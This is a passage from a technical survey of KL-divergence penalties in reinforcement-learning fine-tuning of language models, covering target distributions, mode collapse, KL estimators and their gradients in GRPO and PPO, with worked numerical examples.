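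The thesis also treats successive stages of training as pieces of evidence, with the posterior of one stage serving as the prior of the next. This matches the algebra, because the exponential factors multiply. For example, two rounds on the same reward at β = 0.5, with the second anchored to the result of the first, have the same target as a single round at β = 0.25. Anchoring to a recent model is therefore a weaker constraint than one would infer from β alone.

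### Binary rewards

Verifiable rewards are usually all or nothing, so without a penalty (β = 0), every distribution over correct completions earns the maximum reward. In the example, always writing B, always writing C and tossing a coin between them all score 1. The conditioned reference also scores 1, and the objective does not favor it over the others. Dymetman describes this as a degeneracy of plain policy-gradient methods.

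Any positive β breaks the tie, because among policies that always succeed, the penalized objective ranks highest the one with the smallest KL from the reference, which is the conditioned reference. Optimizing with a very small β is therefore a different problem from optimizing with β = 0, even though the maximum scores are almost the same. However, the conditioned reference outscores any other policy that always succeeds by only β times the difference in their KLs from the reference. For the policy that always writes B, that difference is 0.105 nats. At β = 0.001, this changes the score by about 0.0001, which noise in training could easily hide.

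For an always-correct policy $q$, Dymetman's proof splits the cost into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\ln s+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*),$$

where $s$ is the reference's success rate and $p_*$ is the conditioned reference. The first part is the unavoidable price of always being right. The second is extra movement that the reward did not require. Always writing B costs 2.41 nats, just above the minimum of 2.30. Always writing C costs 4.61, so half of its movement is unnecessary. If developers know how often the reference solves a prompt, they can use this as a yardstick for any KL they measure.

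With binary rewards, the target multiplies the reference's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example, setting β = 0.5 raises the odds from 1/9 to 0.82, which corresponds to the 45% success rate in the table. A target that succeeds 90% of the time requires β = 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target's success rate first and calculating β from it.

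By the same formula, a single β affects easy and hard prompts unequally. At β = 0.5, the target raises a 50% success rate to 88%, but a 1% success rate only to 7%. On hard prompts, the penalty therefore keeps the policy's success rate low even when the checker is perfectly reliable.

### Penalizing the forward KL instead

Developers can also subtract β times the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, and GRPO may do something like this by accident. The target then has a different form. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it by asking when no small shift of probability between responses can improve the objective. Extra probability on a response $y$ is worth $r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. At the optimum this value must be the same number, Λ, for every response, so

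$$p_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}.$$

Λ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 0.5, Λ is 1.085, and the target distribution assigns probabilities of 0.415 to A, 0.527 to B and 0.059 to C. B remains nine times as likely as C under the forward penalty, as it does under the reverse penalty.

The two targets diverge as β falls. At β = 0.1, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.04% under the reverse-KL target and 8.9% under the forward-KL target. Its probability falls exponentially in 1/β under the reverse-KL target, but only about in proportion to β under the forward-KL target. The forward penalty therefore protects better against forgetting behaviors that are common in the reference model.

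A forward-KL penalty gives almost no protection against new behavior. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its target distribution can put probability on responses that have zero probability under the reference, if their reward is higher than that of any response the reference can produce. For example, if a completion D has a reward of 2 and a reference probability of one in ten billion, then at β = 0.5 the reverse-KL target gives D a probability of about three in a billion, while the forward-KL target gives it 72%. If D gets its high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, only the reverse penalty keeps its probability close to zero.

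### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead

A mode is a region of high probability, such as one family of good answers. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, because minimizing it tends to concentrate probability on one mode of a distribution and ignore the others. They describe forward KL as mass-covering, because minimizing it spreads probability over everything the distribution contains. Many researchers attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior, and recommend forward KL to fix it.

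GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook picture assumes a model too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps can only cover one hump or stretch over both, and the direction of the KL determines which. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce both humps, minimizing the KL in either direction leads to the same two-humped distribution, because both divergences are zero only at a perfect match. They demonstrate this by fitting both kinds of model to the same targets.

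The other objection from GX-Chen and colleagues concerns the forward penalty. Maximizing reward minus a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to a fixed target, but they prove that the forward penalty has no such equivalence. Except in trivial cases, the gradient of the forward-penalized objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed distribution, so optimizing it need not produce the mass-covering behavior that textbooks associate with forward KL. Minimizing the forward KL to $p_\beta$ would mean supervised training on samples from $p_\beta$. Methods that generate many responses, keep the good ones and fine-tune on them approximate this.

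For a flexible model, then, diversity depends on what the target looks like. Since $Z$ cancels in a ratio, the reverse-KL target obeys a simple rule for any two responses:

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio stays the same as under the reference at every β. Lowering β to encourage exploration therefore doesn't make the rarer of two correct answers more likely relative to the more common one. Its absolute probability can still rise. In the example, as β falls to zero, C rises from 1% to 10% while B rises from 9% to 90%. Some recipes add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. This does change the ratio, because it flattens the reference distribution. If the bonus is as strong as the penalty, the ratio of B to C falls from nine to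 its square root, three.

If the rewards differ, β determines how much the difference affects the target. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other in the target. A much smaller gap is enough to reverse the reference's preferences. B is nine times as likely as C under the reference, so if C had the higher reward, the two would be equally likely in the target when the gap equals β ln 9. That gap is 1.10 at β = 0.5 but only 0.0022 at β = 0.001. A learned reward model is surely less precise than that, so at such settings its noise can determine which answer is more likely in the target.

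The rule was tested on a toy distribution over 100 tokens with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and was fairly likely under the reference distribution, and the other had a reward of 1 but was less likely. The formula predicted that the target distribution would switch from favoring the first region to favoring the second as β fell below 0.132, and the computed optimum did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

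From this they conclude that common settings specify a target with a single mode, so losing diversity is the correct solution to the problem as posed. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious about divergences. It says the regularizer determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes, so the direction of the KL still matters somewhat.

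Calling a distribution "collapsed" also involves a judgment about which distribution is ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, and a nine-to-one split falls short of that. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the conditioned reference as the ideal for training on verifiable rewards, because it is always correct and keeps all the diversity the base model had among correct answers. By that standard, the same split of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example is ideal. This standard suits someone who wants the model to stay close to the base model, while someone searching for new drugs or proofs has more reason to want the rare answer as often as the common one.

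### Flattening the target with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward so that the target gives all good responses the same probability. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch it picks an anchor $z$, the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every response $y$ at or above it receives

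$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

With the correction, the target gives the good responses equal probability, regardless of their probabilities under the reference. In the example at β = 0.5, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 2.10. The new target is 0.404 for A and 0.298 each for B and C. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.05 nats, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary target.

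GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often, and it still learned the format.

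In a test on open-ended chat, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained against one reward model and scored with another. On the second reward model, GRPO reached 1.32, while MARA reached 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.1, so only the forward version is clearly ahead of GRPO. The forward version also produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, against 4.0 for GRPO. On a measure of diversity in meaning, neither version of MARA beat GRPO, and all the trained models scored below the base model.

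The third test used language models that generate molecules. Researchers in this area want as many different promising candidates as possible from a limited number of evaluations. On two tasks at two thresholds, MARA found 4% to 13% more high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established method. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same. The gains are modest, but MARA requires changing only a few lines of code and needs no separate measure of diversity.

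### When the model cannot match the target

The argument against "mode-seeking" assumes that language models are flexible enough to represent the target, but Dymetman argues that they usually aren't. The optimal next-token probabilities depend on the desirability of each prefix. With a verifiable reward and β near zero, a prefix's desirability is the reference model's chance of completing it correctly. To reproduce the conditioned reference exactly, a model would have to compute this chance at every token, which is much harder than memorizing one correct response. For some quite simple checkers, no autoregressive model can do it.

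Training picks the reachable policy with the smallest reverse KL to the target. As β falls, any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs any difference in KL from the reference. If the reachable policies with the highest success rates repeat a few memorized answers, training then selects those policies.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. It can still succeed by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The conditioned reference, by contrast, gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences with a different middle token.

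Other policies of the same limited kind came much closer to the conditioned reference but were less accurate. The one with the smallest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, slightly above the base model's 35%. When a model cannot represent the target, there is a trade-off between diversity and correctness. Dymetman also tried a policy that could see the whole prefix and could therefore represent the target. Gradient ascent at small β still collapsed, because the steep early gains in success pulled the policy toward a single answer. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

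The direction of the KL matters again in this setting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call reverse KL mode-seeking and argue for other divergences, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse seen across current methods to it. Kruszewski and colleagues make a similar argument and propose aiming directly at the conditioned reference. Reverse KL can't be used for this because it is infinite for any policy that gives any probability to a wrong answer. They instead use a family of divergences with a parameter α, which runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Forward KL here is $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|\pi)$, measured from the target, so it differs from the forward penalty measured from the reference.

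They tested it on proving theorems in Lean, an automatic proof checker. Settings of α near reverse KL gave the most accurate single attempts, while with 256 attempts per theorem, settings near forward KL solved more theorems than any other method they compared. If these models could match the target perfectly, α would make no difference at the optimum. The trade-off suggests that in practice the models or their training fall short of this, and that "mode-seeking" still describes a real feature of the result.

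### A bias in the path of training

Training can also drift away from the reference's ratios without any limit on the model. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the exact gradient of expected reward for a policy that simply chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. For two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$,

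$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

Each outcome's push is proportional to its current probability. B and C have the same reward and therefore the same advantage, initially 0.9, but B receives a push of 0.081 and C only 0.009, so B becomes even more likely relative to C. Solving the equations for the example without a penalty shows that the ratio of B to C grows from 9 to about 73 by the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and to about 240 at 99%. After that it grows very slowly, since the advantages shrink as the wrong answers disappear.

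A KL penalty changes where training ends. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable under expected reward and say that the penalty only opposes it, but with any positive β, the only stationary point that gives every completion some probability is $p_\beta$, where the ratio is back at nine to one. The force that restores the ratio is proportional to β, so when β is very small, a run may stop long before that force has much effect.

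This bias may explain part of the result of the random-number experiment. The answers 1 and 2 earned equal rewards, so the target kept the base model's ratio between them. Yet nearly every ordinary run stopped producing one of the answers, and a minority evidently settled on the one that was less likely under the base model. A target that preserves the base model's ratio can't account for those runs, but they could plausibly result from sampling noise amplified by the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

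The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group of samples. If B appears eight times in a group of sixteen and C once, each B receives a reward of 2 and C receives 16. In practice, a floor on the estimated frequency limits such large rewards. With a floor of 0.2, C would receive 5. In the ideal version, training converges to probabilities proportional to reward, which are 0.5 each for B and C and 0 for A. The reference affects this result only if developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the result toward the reference.

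Each problem in the HypoSpace benchmark has a known set of valid answers, and a model is scored on the share it finds. GRPO found 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of the valid logical programs. With the scaling, these figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. All the methods compared kept a KL penalty to the pretrained model.

The molecule results are harder to trust. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 high-reward molecules, compared with one for REINVENT, which failed to find 100 within 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, and it found its first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

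Inverse scaling also needs outcomes that repeat within a group, since otherwise their frequencies are uninformative. Almost every long response is unique, so developers would have to classify responses by something like the final answer. On a math problem with one correct answer, all correct responses would then count as the same outcome, leaving nothing to balance.

Both remedies weaken the ordinary target's protection against the checker's mistakes. Suppose C is a wrong answer that the checker passes by mistake, and the reference model rarely produces it because people rarely write it. At β = 0.5, the ordinary target gives C a probability of 4.5%. MARA's target gives it 30%, and inverse scaling without a penalty would raise it to 50%.

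## Estimating the KL penalty and its gradient

Training software can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL divergence from responses just sampled from the policy, using one of several estimators. The choice of estimator matters because the penalty affects the policy only through its gradient, and two estimators can give the same value for the divergence but different gradients.

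### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas that later code uses widely. Take a sample $y$ from the policy and let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. Then

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r.$$

The first formula, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's samples is the true divergence, which makes it an unbiased estimator. Individual values of k1 are noisy and can be negative, although the divergence never is. k2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but it is slightly biased.

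The k3 estimator adds $r-1$ to k1. The average of $r$ over the policy's samples is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is one, so adding $r-1$ doesn't change the estimator's average. This term tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise, and adding it makes every estimate zero or positive.

For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), whose reverse KL is 0.368 nats, the estimators give these values:

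| | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (probability 0.9) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Second token (probability 0.1) | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions nearly coincided, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3, and k2's average was off by only 0.2%. When their means were one standard deviation apart, k2's average was off by 25%, while k3 was still unbiased and had the lowest standard deviation. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better. GRPO uses k3, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this choice to k3's low variance and guaranteed non-negativity.

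This advantage disappears when the policy has almost stopped producing something that the reference still produces. In the table, k3 is already slightly noisier than k1. If the policy's probability for the second token falls to 0.001, k3 is 0.19 for nearly every sample but 493 for about one in a thousand. Its standard deviation is then 15.6, against 0.22 for k1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that k3's variance can be infinite and disputes that k3 is better in general.

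Another way to reduce noise is to sample only the prefixes and compute the next-token divergence exactly at each one, then add up the results along the response. This is possible because both models already assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each prefix. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator of this kind. It needs both models' full distributions at every position, whereas Schulman's formulas need only the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

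### Two parts of the gradient

A change in the policy's parameters affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Developers can put the penalty in either of two places. If they add $k$ to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the software differentiates $k$ itself but cannot differentiate through the act of sampling. The update then contains only the term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$. If they subtract $k$ from the reward, the policy gradient treats it as a fixed number, and the update contains only the term $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$. For most estimators, neither term alone is the gradient of the KL divergence, which is

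$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The two-token example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first token. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.1 for the first token and −0.9 for the second. Training moves against the gradient of the penalty, so a positive gradient pulls the policy back toward the reference and a negative one pushes it further away.

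| Penalty | Average gradient | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.202 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.400 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | 0.198 |

**k1 in the reward**, which InstructGPT used, gives the correct gradient. It omits only the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one.

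**k1 in the loss** keeps only that zero-average term. The reference model drops out of the gradient because its probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters. Each sample still contributes a nonzero amount, so the penalty adds noise without anchoring the policy. In a simulation with 100 possible outcomes, Tang and Munos started a policy away from the reference and tried to bring it back with this loss. The divergence increased, probably because the noise made the parameters drift.

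**Using k3 in the reward** can push the policy away from the reference model. Since k3 is never negative, it penalizes tokens that the policy produces too rarely as well as those it produces too often. In the example, the penalty is 2.39 for the second token and 0.14 for the first, so training makes the second token even rarer. k1 would instead give the second token a bonus of 1.61.

GRPO's penalty is **k3 in the loss**. Its derivative is $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to the gradient of the forward KL. This average gradient comes entirely from the term $r-1$, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Tang and Munos show that multiplying this term by a constant λ leaves the estimator's average value unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by λ.

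When the policy is close to the reference, GRPO's factor, $1-r$, nearly equals the correct factor, $-\log r$, but the two diverge quickly as the policy moves away. For a response that is a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the correct factor is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. For a response that is a hundred times less likely, the correct factor is −4.6 and GRPO's is −99. Liu and colleagues note that the restraint saturates in the first case and can cause explosive updates in the second. GRPO's penalty therefore discourages new behavior weakly and the loss of old behavior strongly, as expected from the forward-KL target.

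**k2 in the loss** has the derivative $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the correct expression. Of the three estimators, only k2 works when placed in the loss, even though it is also the only one with the wrong average value. Tang and Munos prove this for samples from the current policy, as do Liu and colleagues. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2 in an estimator called k3+.

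### Penalties on later tokens

These results treat a response as a single choice. In a real response, each token also determines the prefixes that follow. Suppose an opening phrase leads the policy into a style that diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token for the next 500 tokens. The phrase then causes 25 nats of divergence, even if the phrase itself is equally likely under both models. The gradient of the total KL takes this into account:

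$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\rho_s\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\rho_s$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's at token $s$. Each token bears its own penalty and every later one. A loss computed token by token keeps only the terms with $s=t$, even when it uses k2. Placing k1 in the reward gives the full gradient, as long as the algorithm credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. Liu and colleagues' proof that k2 in the loss is equivalent treats the whole response as one action.

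A k3 loss applied token by token is further from the intended objective. It gives the forward-KL gradient at each prefix, but the prefixes are sampled from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses averages over prefixes sampled from the reference model instead. According to Tang and Munos, the resulting gradient is not part of the gradient of any established divergence between whole responses.

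This matters more the further the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001. GRPO's k3 loss and a loss with the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model on the smaller model's own responses, so the divergence was large from the start. The k3 loss barely reduced the divergence, the correct token-level loss reduced it steadily, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster still. Tang and Munos speculate that the difference may also appear in long reinforcement learning runs, which can move the policy far from the reference.

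### Comparisons in training

Experiments with language models mostly match the algebra. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β = 0.5. Using k1 in the loss produced training curves almost identical to those without a penalty. Using k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and rewards and response lengths varied less.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimators on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. With k1 the reward collapsed to zero, and with k3 it stayed low. The k3 estimate in this experiment exponentiates a difference in log-probability over the whole response and can be enormous, so the result is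 weaker evidence about GRPO's k3, which is computed token by token. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) also reports that replacing GRPO's k3 with k2 made training more stable and improved performance on question answering over retrieved documents.

*A Comedy of Estimators* is the broadest comparison of k1 and k3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, sampling all responses from the current policy, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at several of these values, more often for Llama. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

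Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores were 19% higher in relative terms than with k3 in the loss on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and 6% higher in mathematics. Llama gained more in mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). The correct gradient therefore seems to help, but these results do not show that it helps most outside the training domain.

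The 19% figure also comes from comparing two penalties, so it does not show that either is better than no penalty. Scores fell as β rose under both stable arrangements. In a separate test, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 predicted the inputs or outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best.

Some of k1's advantage might come from the strength of the penalty instead of its direction. At the same β, the two arrangements constrain the policy by different amounts, and weaker penalties did better. None of the runs on fresh mathematics responses used a β between 0 and 0.05, so k3 in the loss might have done as well at a lower setting. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy of both sets of models, but neither explained the gap. Another of their tests supports the gradient explanation. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and at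 β = 0.1 this did better than k3 in the loss alone.

### Responses from an older policy

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy. In practice, they often come from an older copy of it, called the sampling policy. PPO and GRPO can make several updates on one batch, and large systems often train asynchronously, with some machines generating responses while others update the model.

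The standard correction is importance sampling, which recovers the average over the current policy by multiplying each sample by the weight $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy. GRPO applies this weight to the reward but not to the KL penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission and replaced $k_3$ with $w\,k_3$. They call their framework Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG).

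Suppose the policy in the two-token example is still (0.9, 0.1), but the samples come from an older version with probabilities (0.7, 0.3). This change is larger than one would expect between updates, but it makes the effect easy to see. Without the weight, k3 averages 0.82 instead of 0.368, because the second token appears three times as often as it should. When k3 is used as a loss, its average gradient is 1.11, more than five times the correct 0.198. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* includes a warning that k3 estimates neither direction of the KL on tokens from any source other than the scored policy.

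RPG's weight also repairs the direction of the gradient. Since $w$ contains the current policy, differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla_\theta(w\,k_3)=w\big[(1-r)+(r-1-\log r)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The terms in $r$ cancel and leave the correct factor for reverse KL. This works even on fresh responses, where $w$ equals one but its derivative is not zero. In the example, the average gradient returns to 0.198. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same correction to k3 and reports that it helps training converge stably. The paper notes that the original k3 gradient becomes very large on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference.

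Other estimators also need the weight on older responses. Without it, k2 in the loss is biased, though usually less than k1 or k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The gradient of an unweighted k1 loss no longer averages to zero. Minimizing this loss lowers the probability of the sampled responses regardless of the reference, which pushes the current policy away from its recent versions. When k1 is in the reward, PPO's probability ratio multiplies the penalty along with the rest of the reward, so developers do not need to add a separate correction, as Liu and colleagues note.

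Weighting each token by its own ratio still leaves some bias, because the prefixes also came from the sampling policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. Small per-token differences compound over a long response, so these products make the gradient extremely noisy, and most implementations use only the current token's ratio. RPG's formula is therefore exact for the next-token divergence at the prefixes in the data, but not for the total KL.

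Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to six percentage points higher than that of DAPO, a recipe without a reference penalty, on AIME mathematics competition problems. Their method also clips the importance weights differently and regularly updates the reference model, so the corrected penalty may not be the only cause of the gain.

A KL penalty with a biased gradient can still help when the training data come from an outdated policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 asynchronously on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level lets the sampling policy fall further behind the policy being trained. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. They found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on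 mathematics at level 10. None of these penalties had an unbiased gradient, but pulling the policy toward a fixed model evidently helped offset errors from outdated responses.

### What β leaves out

Normalization also changes how strongly a given β anchors the policy. When k1 is part of the reward, software usually normalizes the reward and the penalty together, which preserves the balance between them. GRPO divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation and adds the KL loss unchanged. If one response in four is correct, the standard deviation is 0.43, so a β of 0.04 has the same effect as a β of 0.017 with raw rewards. If one response in 64 is correct, the equivalent β is 0.005. If every response in the group receives the same reward, only the penalty moves the policy.

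Two runs that report the same β may therefore be anchored very differently, and a run with k1 in the loss is not anchored at all. A few configuration settings can make this difference, and Shah and colleagues list the ones that put k1 in the reward in three popular training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. To compare two penalties, a reader needs to know β, the estimator, whether it is in the reward or the loss, how older responses are handled, and how the penalty is normalized. The total KL of the finished model measures more directly how far the policy moved, provided the developers estimate it without bias on fresh responses.

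## Penalties on distance from the start and limits on each update

Papers use the phrase "KL regularization" for two different constraints. One is a penalty on the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. The other limits its distance from the sampling policy, the recent copy of the model that generated the responses. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, write out GRPO's objective, which contains both. For each token it is

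$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $w_t$ is the importance weight. Training replaces the sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ with a newer copy for each batch, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays the same.

The two constraints can have similar formulas. The method in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) subtracts β times a log-ratio from the reward, as InstructGPT's training did, but measures the ratio against the version of the policy that collected the data. A run can therefore be "KL-regularized" without any constraint keeping the policy close to the model it started from.

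### Trust regions

Responses from the sampling policy are reliable for improving the current policy only while the two policies are close. Some algorithms therefore keep each update within a neighborhood of the sampling policy, called a trust region. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2015, maximizes the average of $w_t A$ over the sampled tokens while capping the divergence between the two policies.

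This average is only approximate, because the prefixes still come from the sampling policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting error for language models. For responses of up to $T$ tokens and rewards of at most ξ in size, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions at any prefix. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If $D$ is small enough, any estimated gain larger than the error term is a real gain.

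The guarantee is too weak to use directly. With 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, keeping the error term below 0.01 requires $D$ to stay below 0.00007. Developers often use limits more than a thousand times looser, so the support for those limits comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

### PPO's clipped ratio

TRPO's constraint requires second-order calculations, which take a lot of compute for large models. PPO replaces the constraint with the clip in the formula above, usually with ε = 0.2.

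Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the response has a positive advantage. Each pass over the batch makes the token more likely. Once its probability exceeds 0.36, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the clipped term becomes the smaller of the two. That term is constant, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a negative advantage, this happens once the token's probability falls below 0.24.

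The clip blocks only updates that would move a token further from the sampling policy. If updates to other tokens have pushed this token down to 0.20 although its advantage is positive, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still bring the token back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) therefore describes PPO's rule as a test of distance and a test of direction, because PPO drops a token only if it is already too far from the sampling policy and the update would take it further.

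On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. It matters only when training makes several updates on the same batch, or when the responses came from an older version of the policy. Even then, a large step or the combined effect of updates to other tokens can move a token's ratio past the boundary, and the clip does not push it back.

Çağatan and colleagues tested how many times a batch of responses can be reused before clipping no longer keeps training stable. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using each batch up to 16 times. GRPO became unstable at around 8 uses and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

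### How small steps add up

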